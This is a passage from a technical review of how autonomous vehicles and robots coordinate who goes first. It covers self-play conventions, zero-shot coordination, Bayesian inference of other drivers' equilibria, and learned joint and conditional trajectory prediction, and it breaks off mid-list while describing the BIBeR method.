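Vehicles could exchange messages instead of guessing, with one offering to yield and the other accepting. But Qi and colleagues warn that delays, interference and unclear protocols make this unreliable, especially between different kinds of vehicle. If a reply is lost, the vehicle that offered to yield doesn't know whether the other accepted. Both sides also need the equipment. If 30% of cars had compatible radios, both cars would have one in only 9% of random two-car encounters, and a cyclist or pedestrian may have none. A planner that relies on messages therefore needs another way to choose an equilibrium when no message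 arrives.

### How self-play creates a convention

In self-play, a program learns by practising against copies of itself in a simulation. It can settle on a convention that no engineer chose.

Suppose a single neural network controls every car at the passage and can see which end each car comes from. After early crashes, it learns to go rarely. If cars from the north then happen to go slightly more than 9.4% of the time, cars from the south do better by yielding, which makes going more attractive for the northern cars. The network ends up with a "north goes first" rule and an average cost of 2. Another training run may, by chance, produce a "south goes first" rule instead.

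Each of these policies works perfectly with copies of itself. But if the two meet, both cars go when the "north first" car comes from the north and both wait when it comes from the south, so the average cost is (100 + 10)/2 = 55. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained by self-play may learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", but a partner from another training run would take it as information about colour.

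Cross-play reveals this problem by testing a policy with separately designed or trained partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the same training method several times from different random starting points, pair the resulting policies, and enter the scores in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. A large gap between the two averages is a sign that the policies rely on arbitrary conventions. A small gap is only weak evidence that a policy will work with another company's software, because every policy in the table came from the same program. The paper therefore also pairs policies from different implementations of one algorithm.

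### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with a new partner without practicing together. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several firms, and illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Both get 1 point if they choose the same lever. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers match only one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead, both should choose it, because they then get 0.9 for certain, while choosing at random among the other nine gives each an average of 0.11. Agents trained by self-play never choose the 0.9 lever, because two copies of the same agent can always agree on one worth 1 point.

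Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with partners whose view of the world has its labels shuffled. It looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J here stands for the shared reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. At the passage, swapping north and south is such a relabelling. A "north first" rule would fail in training because the partner's north might be the agent's south. A "nearer car first" rule would survive, since relabelling does not change distances.

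Other-Play has limits even when both designers use it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) examines a game in which two agents choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Other-Play rates these policies equally, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches. A designer must also tell the program in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. A more important problem for roads is that Other-Play removes the labels that people use as focal points, such as "right" in "keep right", which helps human drivers because it means the same thing to everyone.

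Later methods try to restore some common ground. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, off-belief learning first trains agents to read earlier actions only for their literal content, then allows more interpretation at later levels. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents read each other's attention and converge on a shared choice during play.

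Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that general-purpose language models do better than these specialised methods on two standard tests. The models wrote each policy as a computer program and improved it by running it against itself, without access to the partners it would later be paired with. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, ordinary self-play scored 194 with its own partner and −30 in cross-play, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own partners and 218 in cross-play. The language models had the best cross-play scores in all six layouts.

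In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the models written conventions that human players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs cooperated better than earlier zero-shot methods. Giving a driving policy the local highway code would be a similar step. However, the players in these games share a score, whereas two drivers at the passage disagree about who should wait.

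### Self-play on the road

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published demonstration of self-play for driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. One network with six million parameters controlled all the moving cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

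Each agent earned rewards for reaching its goals and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs. The weights of these terms varied from agent to agent, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent observed its own weights but not the others', so it could not rely on an approaching car to behave as it would, even though the same network controlled both.

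The policy, trained without any human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it caused and could have avoided only five of them. In a separate long simulation with cautious settings, its cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Every car in that simulation ran the same policy, so the result shows that the policy works well with copies of itself. The benchmarks are better evidence of how it handles other drivers, but the other cars in them mostly follow simple rules. In Waymax, those cars follow the paths of recorded human drivers while a formula sets their speed.

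Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, looked directly at which conventions emerge. They trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for yielding where the signs require it. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the yield lines changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the way the cars settled who went first had almost nothing to do with the traffic rule.

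This causes trouble with other kinds of traffic. In CARLA, the policies of Sisask and colleagues became stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In some of these, the car pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and neither did anything to end the standoff.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests a self-play policy in several kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares the policy with PDM, a planner that uses hand-written rules.

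| Planner and scenes | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy, interactive scenes | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| PDM, interactive scenes | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Self-play policy, random scenes | 65 | 58 | 53 |
| PDM, random scenes | 67 | 64 | 57 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy has overfitted to its training partners, but PDM's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. PDM never trained with the self-play cars, yet it also scores best among them, so self-play traffic must be easier to drive in. When moved from self-play to recorded traffic, the two planners lose similar amounts in random scenes, 11 and 10 points. In interactive scenes, the self-play policy loses 22 points and PDM loses 9. PDM starts from a lower score in these scenes, so the proportional losses are closer, at 38% and 29%.

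Collision rates are stronger evidence. The policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many in rule-based traffic. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce collisions in rule-based traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied driving styles with narrowing this gap, although doing so took far more computation.

Self-play can still produce some human conventions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its self-play policies learned to drive on the left in left-hand traffic without explicit supervision. Its simulator penalises driving against a lane's direction. A map can show that direction, but not who usually waits at an unmarked narrow street.

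### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A small amount of human data can steer self-play towards a convention that people use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a network to imitate recorded drivers. They freeze this network, called the anchor, and train a new policy by self-play while minimising

L = L_RL + λ · E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)].

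L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy π earns more reward. D_KL measures how far π's action probabilities are from those of the anchor τ, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is especially large when the policy almost never takes an action that the anchor often takes. If two conventions earn nearly the same reward, the penalty can lead the policy to learn the human one.

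The deliberately simple reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. With 30 minutes of human driving and about 60 years of simulated practice, the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human drivers fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. A model that only imitated people had a rate of 1.6% after learning from 52 days of driving. The remaining collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs instead of 0.6%.

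It is harder to tell how much of this improvement comes from learning who goes first, because the anchored cars also drove more slowly. They kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions, but they took 64 time steps on average to finish a run instead of 38, and slower cars would probably cause fewer collisions under any convention. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

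Other projects draw the human influence from different sources. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behavior during self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that imitates drivers in Boston and adapts it by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 42% to over 90%, and the paths became more like those of recorded Singapore drivers. But every car in the adaptation ran the same policy, which had learned its habits in Boston, so it could not learn a Singapore custom that the map and basic traffic data do not reveal.

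*DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself, had no consistent benchmark advantage over training one car among recorded and rule-based vehicles. But policies trained with a fixed set of partners can do worse with different ones. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against recorded drivers, the at-fault collision rate was 0.2–0.3% with such drivers but 0.8–1.2% with copies of the policies.

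Recorded drivers are also a poor test of whether a policy can cope with another driver's convention. A recorded car that waited will wait for the same time in the replay and then drive on, whatever the automated car does. If both cars are waiting, this ends the standoff. A real driver might keep waiting, or start at the same moment as the automated car. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that good results with replays and rule-based cars may not transfer to the road.

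A policy can still adapt to a convention it did not learn if it responds to what the other driver does. In one of Gigaflow's diagnostic tests, the policy turned left across an oncoming car's path when that car yielded, and waited when the car kept coming. In training, the policy could not observe other drivers' styles, so it could predict what they would do next only from their movements.

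## Inferring the equilibrium from how others move

A driver who expects to go first at the narrow passage approaches it differently from one who expects to wait. A planner with a list of equilibria can therefore treat the equilibrium the other driver is following as a hidden state and estimate it from the driver's observed motion.

### Bayes' rule at the narrow passage

Let b(k) be the planner's current belief in equilibrium k, and x̂(k) the next observation that equilibrium predicts. When the actual observation x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

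b′(k) = p(x | x̂(k)) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(x | x̂(j)) · b(j).

The sum runs over every equilibrium j on the list, so that the new beliefs add up to 1. The factor p(x | x̂(k)) is a deviation model, which the planner needs because people do not follow a computed equilibrium exactly. A common choice is the Gaussian

p(x | x̂(k)) ∝ exp[−(x − x̂(k))² / (2σ²)],

where the standard deviation σ sets how far people typically stray from the prediction.

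Suppose car A predicts that B will approach at 5 m/s if it means to go first and at 4 m/s if it means to yield, with σ = 0.5 m/s. A initially considers the two equally likely, then measures 4.3 m/s. This is 0.7 m/s below the first prediction and 0.3 m/s above the second, so the two factors are 0.375 and 0.835. The probability that B means to go first falls to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.835) = 0.31. If A keeps reading 4.3 m/s and the readings are independent, the probability falls to 0.17 after two readings, 0.083 after three and 0.018 after five. With the delays assumed earlier for the passage, A should go once the chance that B will go is below 9.4%, so three readings are enough.

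Readings a tenth of a second apart are rarely independent, though. A driver who is slow in one reading will be slow in the next, whatever the reason. If the deviations in every pair of readings have a correlation of 0.5, five readings leave the probability at 0.21 instead of 0.018. The choice of σ also matters: with σ = 1 m/s, five independent readings of 4.3 m/s lower the probability only to 0.27. A planner can therefore be far too confident even when its list of equilibria and its predictions are right.

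### Strategy alignment

In 2020, Peters and colleagues built a planner around this update. The robot infers which equilibrium the people around it have settled on, then adopts the same one, a task they called strategy alignment. The method resembles a particle filter, with one equilibrium per particle.

1. Draw random starting strategies for all the agents and solve the game from each. In the experiments these were S-shaped paths with random turn rates and accelerations, 50 of them for three agents and 150 for five. Every solution starts with a weight of 1.
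2. Every tenth of a second, observe where everyone is and how they are moving.
3. Solve each particle's game again from the previous state, starting from that particle's last solution.
4. Predict the current state. Use the control that the robot really applied, and for everyone else the controls that the particle's equilibrium prescribes.
5. Multiply the particle's weight by the Gaussian probability of the observed state, given the prediction.
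6. Merge particles whose trajectories are nearly the same, and combine their weights.
7. Take the particle with the largest weight and apply the robot's part of that equilibrium.

The local solver's tendency to keep the order it started from is useful in the third step because each particle keeps its identity from one step to the next, so evidence about it can accumulate. A side effect of the sixth step is that an equilibrium reached from many starting guesses begins with more weight, even if people seldom choose it.

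The last step is to follow a single equilibrium, because a weighted average of several usually isn't something anyone would do. Suppose a robot and a person are walking straight towards each other. In one equilibrium both step half a metre to their own right, and in the other both step half a metre to their left. Either way, they pass a metre apart. A robot that gives "right" a probability of 70% and averages its two plans will step 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 metres to its right. It then passes 0.7 metres from a person who goes right and 0.3 metres from one who goes left, which is too close in both cases. At the passage, a car that averages 5 and 4 m/s drives at 4.5 m/s, and an observer who considers both equilibria equally likely learns nothing from that speed. The drawback of following the most likely equilibrium is that the robot acts the same way whether that equilibrium has a probability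 of 51% or 99%.

For three agents crossing an open space, Peters and colleagues found eight kinds of equilibrium. Six are the possible orders of passing through the middle. In the other two, all three agents circle at almost constant speed, either clockwise or anticlockwise. These two patterns, which are impossible at a single gap, had the lowest costs for all three agents.

In one experiment, the robot only watched three simulated agents and predicted their paths over the next ten seconds. The comparison method also solved the game again after each observation, but it picked an equilibrium at random instead of inferring it. Over 100 simulations, both methods predicted well at the start and end of the ten seconds because both had the agents' current positions and destinations. Inferring the equilibrium reduced the error in between, when the agents work out who passes whom.

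The robot then took part, again in 100 simulations. Both the robot and the simulated people had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it stuck to one chosen at random. The robot's gain was larger with five agents, because a random choice is less likely to be compatible with four others. However, the simulated people followed equilibria from the same solver that produced the robot's hypotheses, so these results show that the inference works when its model is right. Peters and colleagues left a study with real people to future work.

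The method is fast enough only for small groups. For three agents, computing a solution took 50 milliseconds from scratch and just under 2 milliseconds when starting from the previous one, so the planner could update all 50 particles within one time step. For five agents, an update took 131 milliseconds per particle, or 19.7 seconds for all 150 on a single thread. Merging and discarding particles reduced the average planning step to 3.2 seconds, still 32 times the length of a time step.

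### Comparing paths and comparing costs

A simpler rule can work when there are only two equilibria. Bhatt and colleagues tested one with a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which had to swap places with a person. The robot had two precomputed equilibria, one in which both keep to their right and one in which both keep to their left. As the person walked, the robot measured the Fréchet distance between the person's path so far and the person's path in each equilibrium. While the two distances differed by less than a fixed threshold, the robot treated the person's choice as unknown. Once the difference exceeded the threshold, it followed the closer equilibrium. In their example, the distances were almost equal after two seconds and clearly different after four.

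The robot avoided the person and reached its goal in all ten runs, but ten runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate. A robot that failed in 26% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing ten in a row without failure. The experimenters also asked the person to yield to the left or right at random, so each run had a definite side for the robot to infer. The trial did not test what happens when a person waits to see what the robot does.

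Comparing predicted and actual paths works badly when the equilibria begin alike. *MPOGames* (Drews and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two cars merge into one lane and either may go first. Near the merge point, the next stretch of the predicted path is similar in both equilibria. An estimator that compared only positions gave the two similar probabilities there, although the wrong one's cost had become much higher.

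Their alternative comes from maximum-entropy games, which assume that people choose good actions more often than bad ones but don't always choose the best. The probability of an action u in state x is

π(u | x) ∝ exp(−Q(x, u)/α),

where Q is the expected cost of taking that action and carrying on from there, and α sets how careless people are. If Q is quadratic near the best action, this is a Gaussian with variance α divided by the curvature of the cost. Deviations that cost the driver little are therefore common and expensive ones are rare, so σ no longer has to be the same for every manoeuvre. In the merging example, the resulting belief kept the two orders apart.

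A quadratic approximation has only one peak, so it can represent only one equilibrium at a time. The algorithm in *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) runs several such approximations in parallel, groups the results to remove duplicates, and applies Bayes' rule to the other agents' controls to infer which equilibrium they are following. In a simulated race, a slower car in front tried to block a faster one that could overtake on either side. A planner that kept a single equilibrium blocked one side but continued to predict an overtake there after the rear car had clearly turned towards the other side. The planner with several equilibria detected the change and blocked both attempts.

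A belief also needs a starting point. One option in the racing paper gives more weight to equilibria with a low total cost for everyone. At the passage, this makes both orders equally likely because they have the same total cost. The other, which the paper uses when it updates from past controls, gives more weight to equilibria that are good for the ego vehicle. That may be harmless when both cars are racing, but at the passage it is wishful thinking. With α = 4 seconds and delays of 0 seconds for going first and 4 seconds for going second, each driver starts out 73% confident of going first.

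Social norms are a better source. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied two robot arms that share a table, each moving its own object to its own target. The probability of an equilibrium a is proportional to the product of a norm and an inferred personality:

p(a) ∝ p_norm(a) × p_personality(a), with p_norm(a) ∝ exp(−λ minᵢ cᵢ(a)).

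Here cᵢ is agent i's completion time, and λ sets how strongly the norm counts. The norm favours the equilibrium in which one of the agents finishes soonest, so the arm with the shorter clear path usually goes first. The personality term allows for people who ignore the norm, for example by always expecting the other arm to wait.

After each replanning, every new equilibrium starts from the current position, so the path already travelled no longer distinguishes one from another. Bansal and colleagues address this by using that path to infer which agent's interests the person's choices favour. They assume that this tendency stays constant and use it to weight the new equilibria. In 30 trials per planner with simulated people who were selfish, defensive or norm-following, the inferring robot finished about as quickly as a selfish robot, and the simulator halted the arms to prevent a collision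 far less often. A purely defensive robot caused even fewer of these stops but took the longest.

### Inferring goals with the same rule

When the hidden quantity is a goal, the problem is called an inverse game, in which the planner infers the costs or destinations that would explain the observed motion. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer where another car is heading from its recent motion and, in some experiments, a camera image. For each candidate goal, a game solver computes an equilibrium, and the deviation model is a Gaussian centred on the motion in that equilibrium.

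Solving a game for every candidate during the drive would take too long, so Jain and colleagues train a neural network in advance. One part of the network compresses the last 15 time steps of motion into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers. Another part turns samples from that distribution into goals. During training, the solver computes how a car with each sampled goal would drive, and the network is adjusted so that the result matches the recording. The training data don't need labels for the true goals. On the road, the planner uses only the network, which draws 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds.

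A car approaching a junction drives in much the same way whether it will go straight or turn left, so its early motion is almost equally likely under many goals. A maximum-likelihood method, which ignores prior knowledge and picks the goal that best fits the motion, can then choose a nearly arbitrary goal. Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations of such a junction for each method. The table gives collision rates for encounters in which the other car turned left. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did with a planner that knew the true goal.

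| What the planner used | Other car arrived first | Ego vehicle arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Full belief over goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most likely goal under that belief | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum-likelihood goal, random first guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Goal drawn from the prior, with no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The maximum-likelihood planner did barely better than a planner that ignored the other car's motion. Most of the improvement came from combining the motion with a learned prior, and a smaller part came from planning with the whole belief over equilibria instead of only the most likely one.

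Sometimes waiting for more data does not help. In a motorway example, a car was stuck behind a slower one, so its speed gave no information about how fast its driver wanted to go. The network correctly returned a broad belief, close to its prior. An image can help in cases where motion is uninformative. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for indicators. When the left-turning car arrived first, adding the image reduced collisions from 1.57% to zero. In a subtler test, lorries could not turn left because of a height limit, and cars turned left half the time. Adding the image reduced collisions with left-turning cars from 1.73% to 0.58%. Jain and colleagues built these correlations into the tests, and all the encounters were simulated, so the size of the benefit in real traffic is unknown.

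The solver returns one equilibrium for each goal. If a left-turning driver chooses to wait when the solver's equilibrium has them go, the method may treat their slow approach as evidence about where they are heading.

### What the inference takes for granted

All these methods can only choose among the hypotheses they have. Suppose B is about to turn into a driveway before the passage and slows to 1 m/s. That speed is six standard deviations from the prediction for yielding and eight from the prediction for going first. Bayes' rule compares only those two hypotheses, so it gives yielding a probability above 99.9999%, although neither hypothesis fits. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer an equilibrium that none of the starting guesses reaches, and So, Stachowicz and Theodorou offer no guarantee that theirs finds every equilibrium. One safeguard is to add a "none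 of these" hypothesis that gives every speed from 0 to 10 m/s the same probability. Even with a prior of only 5%, it would receive nearly all the probability after a reading of 1 m/s, which would show that the planner's predictions for B are unreliable.

Strategy alignment also assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves. Peters and colleagues justify this by people's ability to communicate through subtle cues that are hard for robots to read. The assumption holds automatically when there is only one other driver. But if a van driver and a cyclist each expect to go first, no single equilibrium describes both, and the weights may swing between equilibria with each new movement. People may also understand the game itself differently. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) allows for this by inferring what each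 agent believes about the others' aims.

Econometricians face a related problem when they estimate payoffs from recorded behaviour. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) has to assume that the same equilibrium is played whenever the game is in the same state, because otherwise the data would mix several equilibria. If northern drivers go first at some passages and southern drivers at others, both groups could appear to choose at random in the pooled data.

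People also change their minds. After fifty readings of 4.3 m/s, A is practically certain that B will yield. If B then speeds up, A may read 4.7, which favours going first as strongly as 4.3 favoured yielding. The plain update would need another fifty such readings, or five seconds at ten readings a second, to return to an even belief. A can recover faster if it allows for a 2% chance at each step that B has changed its mind. Its belief that B will go first then never falls below about 1.6%, and four readings of 4.7 bring it above one half. The method of So, Stachowicz and Theodorou gets a similar effect by using only the most recent controls. In Peters and colleagues' model the hidden equilibrium can change, but their algorithm has no step that moves weight from one equilibrium to another, and they left that extension to future work. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) studies people who switch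 goals while working with a robot. Its robot prefers actions that help with only a few of the remaining goals, because these narrow down what the person wants more quickly.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the other driver's motion reveals a choice they have already made, because the driver may be reacting to the ego vehicle. Suppose A has crept forward, and a driver who means to go first would respond by slowing to 4.4 m/s. If B's measured speed is 4.3 m/s, the probability that B will go first is then 0.54 instead of 0.31, so the speed is weak evidence for B going first rather than evidence against it.

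*TRACER* (Hu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into a planner for teams of robots among people. The planner predicts how each person would respond to every candidate plan, then chooses one. After the robots carry out the first part of that plan, the planner updates its belief about each person from what the robots did and how that person responded, not from predicted responses to plans the robots never carried out. It keeps its belief about each person from one planning step to the next instead of starting over.

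Even then, the other driver may also be making inferences. Stachowicz and Theodorou avoid this by assuming that the others have already settled on an equilibrium and wrongly believe that the ego vehicle knows which one. The assumption fails at the passage if both cars use the estimator described above. If both approach cautiously at 4.3 m/s, each concludes after three readings that the other is yielding, and both go.

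Bansal and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they replaced the simulated people in their experiment with six real ones, who steered one of the arms with a gamepad. The inferring robot, which had done well in simulation, had more safety stops than either the selfish or the defensive robot. Stops became rarer with practice for those two robots, but for the inferring robot they increased and then levelled off, perhaps because people found it hard to adapt to a partner that kept adapting to them. The robot's ability to act faster than the people may also have contributed. Six participants were too few for significance tests.

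## Predicting several joint futures with learned models

The beliefs described so far depend on cost functions that an engineer wrote. A neural network can instead learn what drivers usually do from recorded traffic. It predicts several possible futures and gives each a probability, without solving a game.

### What goes in and what comes out

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a model from the robotaxi company Waymo, predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text. The network receives the map, the traffic lights and the last second of everyone's motion, then generates the next eight seconds in half-second steps. At each step, it assigns probabilities to 169 possible changes in each agent's motion and draws one for each agent. It feeds the draws back in before the next step, so the agents can react to one another. Training raises the probability of the changes that recorded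 drivers made.

Each run of the network produces one possible future. The Waymo researchers draw up to 512 futures from each of up to eight copies of the network, group similar ones, and keep six groups with a probability for each. A planner can use these probabilities as it would use weights on equilibria. It needs no separate Bayesian update, because the network computes new probabilities from the latest second of motion.

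### Keeping the futures apart

Suppose a car near a merge covers 20 metres in the next two seconds if its driver goes first and 8 metres if the driver yields, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each. A network that outputs one distance and minimises squared error will predict 14 metres, although no driver in the recordings covers that distance. This prediction has an average squared error of 36, compared with 72 for predicting either 20 or 8.

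*Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mode collapse both for this merging of distant outcomes into an infeasible one and for a model that outputs only the most likely outcome. A model with several outputs can still merge the outcomes, since all its outputs could settle at 14 metres. *GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) adjusts only the predicted path that came closest to the recording. If one output starts nearer 20 metres and another nearer 8, each kind of recording adjusts only the output nearest to it, and the two move apart. Another term in the loss raises the probability of the closest path, so the probabilities come to reflect how often each outcome occurs. Other models start from a varied set of goals or manoeuvres and predict a path for each. MotionLM needs neither method, because a distribution over 169 separate choices can give high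 probability to speeding up and slowing down and little to anything in between.

Most remedies for mode collapse aim at variety in routes, such as turning left or going straight, and Hugenholtz and colleagues found little work on variety in who goes first. They tested four models on recorded encounters in which two vehicles' paths crossed or merged. The line between the two vehicles rotates clockwise if one yields and anticlockwise if the other does, so the direction of rotation identifies the order. They tested predictions only up to the moment when one order became physically inevitable. The models suffered from mode collapse, and in some encounters they still missed the correct order just before that moment. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this failure because they measure the distance between predicted and actual positions, and two forecasts with similar errors can predict opposite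 orders.

### Marginal, joint and conditional predictions

A marginal prediction gives the possible futures of each agent alone, while a joint prediction gives the possible futures of all the agents together. For example, when cars A and B reach a merge in a set of recordings, one always goes and the other always yields, and each is equally likely to go first. Marginal predictions give each car an even chance of going first, but only a joint prediction includes the fact that one car yields when the other goes.

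| Outcome | Marginals multiplied together | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 25% | 50% |
| B goes, A yields | 25% | 50% |
| Both go | 25% | 0% |
| Both yield | 25% | 0% |

Both marginals are correct, but multiplying them gives half the probability to outcomes that never occur. If A's planner assigns a 50% chance to B going, then with the delays assumed earlier for the narrow passage, A's expected delay is 50 if it goes and 7 if it yields, so A yields. If B's planner makes the same calculation, B yields too.

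Removing collisions from the forecast does not make it accurate. If a planner removes "both go" and rescales the remaining probabilities, the probability of "both yield" rises to a third. *M2I* (2022) adds that a pair of paths can be free of collisions and still be wrong, because a driver turning left may slow down to keep clear of another car, and a prediction made for that driver alone will miss this. Predicting every combination directly takes a lot of computation, though, since 300 possible goals for each of two agents make 90,000 pairs.

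Seff and colleagues measured the benefit of joint prediction by switching off the exchange of information between agents in their model. Predicted paths overlapped implausibly at a rate of 4.0% without the exchange and 2.9% with it. A trained joint model therefore makes impossible outcomes rarer, whereas the table excludes them.

To predict what will happen if it goes, A needs a conditional prediction, which neither kind of forecast provides. A conditional prediction answers the question posed in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A planner that fixes its forecast of B before choosing its own plan assumes that its actions won't change B's behaviour. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) attributes excessive caution and deadlock at dense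 merges and narrow passages to this assumption. Its planner queries a learned traffic model again for each candidate plan.

In one scene from *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the model sensibly predicted that another car would slow down if the ego vehicle moved into its lane, and keep its speed if the ego vehicle braked in its own lane. In another scene, the predicted cars failed to respond to changes in the ego vehicle's plan, and some plans ended in predicted collisions.

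### When a correlation looks like a response

A planner can go wrong by using a conditional probability from a joint prediction to predict how another driver will respond. In the table, A goes in 50% of cases and B yields in all of those cases, so the probability that B yields given that A goes is 100%. If A's planner uses this as a prediction of B's response, it will treat going as safe. But drivers in the recordings avoided collisions by going when they saw the other yielding, so the recordings don't show what B does when A goes whether or not B is yielding. If B's planner uses the same model, it also treats going as safe, and the cars collide.

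Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, demonstrate the error with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the robot would normally yield. Instead, it plans to accelerate hard to 10 m/s. In ordinary simulated traffic, a car in the robot's position goes first mainly when the other has already slowed. Conditioning on the plan therefore selects cases where the human is slow, and in the resulting forecast the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and braked much later than forecast when yielding.

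The difference is between seeing the robot accelerate and making it accelerate. Write x₁, …, x_T for the robot's planned states and y₁, …, y_T for the human's. Ordinary conditioning gives

p(y₁, …, y_T | x₁, …, x_T),

in which the end of the plan can influence the forecast of the human's first move. A forecast for a plan that the robot imposes should let the human react only to what has already happened:

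p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁, x₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A model that generates motion step by step can do this by replacing the ego vehicle's drawn moves with the planned ones.

Standard benchmarks give higher scores to models that use later parts of the car's plan to forecast what other drivers do earlier, even though those drivers can't react to moves the car hasn't made yet. Tang and colleagues measured how much each third of a six-second plan improved the forecast of the first two seconds by Trajectron++, a widely used predictor. The last two thirds should have contributed nothing, but each contributed about 30% as much as the first. When the researchers blocked this leak, those contributions fell to zero, and the apparent benefit of knowing the plan shrank from 13.4% to 4.8% on one measure of accuracy. In MotionLM, giving the model the whole plan at once improved the main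 accuracy score by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% when the plan was revealed step by step. Seff and colleagues describe how the more accurate version could cause a crash when an automated car is waiting behind another car. In the data, followers move off when leaders do, so a model given the follower's plan to move off predicts that the leader will go too. The plan then looks safe, and the automated car could hit the stationary car in front.

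Respecting the order of events solves only part of the problem. A driver may go because another driver has waved them through, and a model whose input doesn't include the wave may learn that going makes other drivers yield.

### Adding game reasoning to learned predictions

*GameFormer* structures a neural network according to level-k game theory, in which a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, who respond to level-0 players. The first layer predicts each agent's path separately, and each later layer revises those predictions in response to the other agents' paths from the previous layer. The network therefore runs a fixed number of rounds of reasoning rather than computing an equilibrium. Training rewards resemblance to human driving and penalises closeness to the paths the other agents might take. In tests on recorded traffic, adding this penalty reduced the share of the network's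 plans that led to a collision from 4.17% to 1.98%. Four rounds of reasoning gave the fewest collisions.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network and the game separate. Its method, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), starts from marginal predictions and finds which of them are compatible.

1. A trained network, LAformer, reads the nearby lanes and two seconds of past motion. For each surrounding car it returns five possible four-second paths with probabilities.
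2. A rule-based generator proposes 128 plans for the ego vehicle, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones, at various speeds. All start equally probable.
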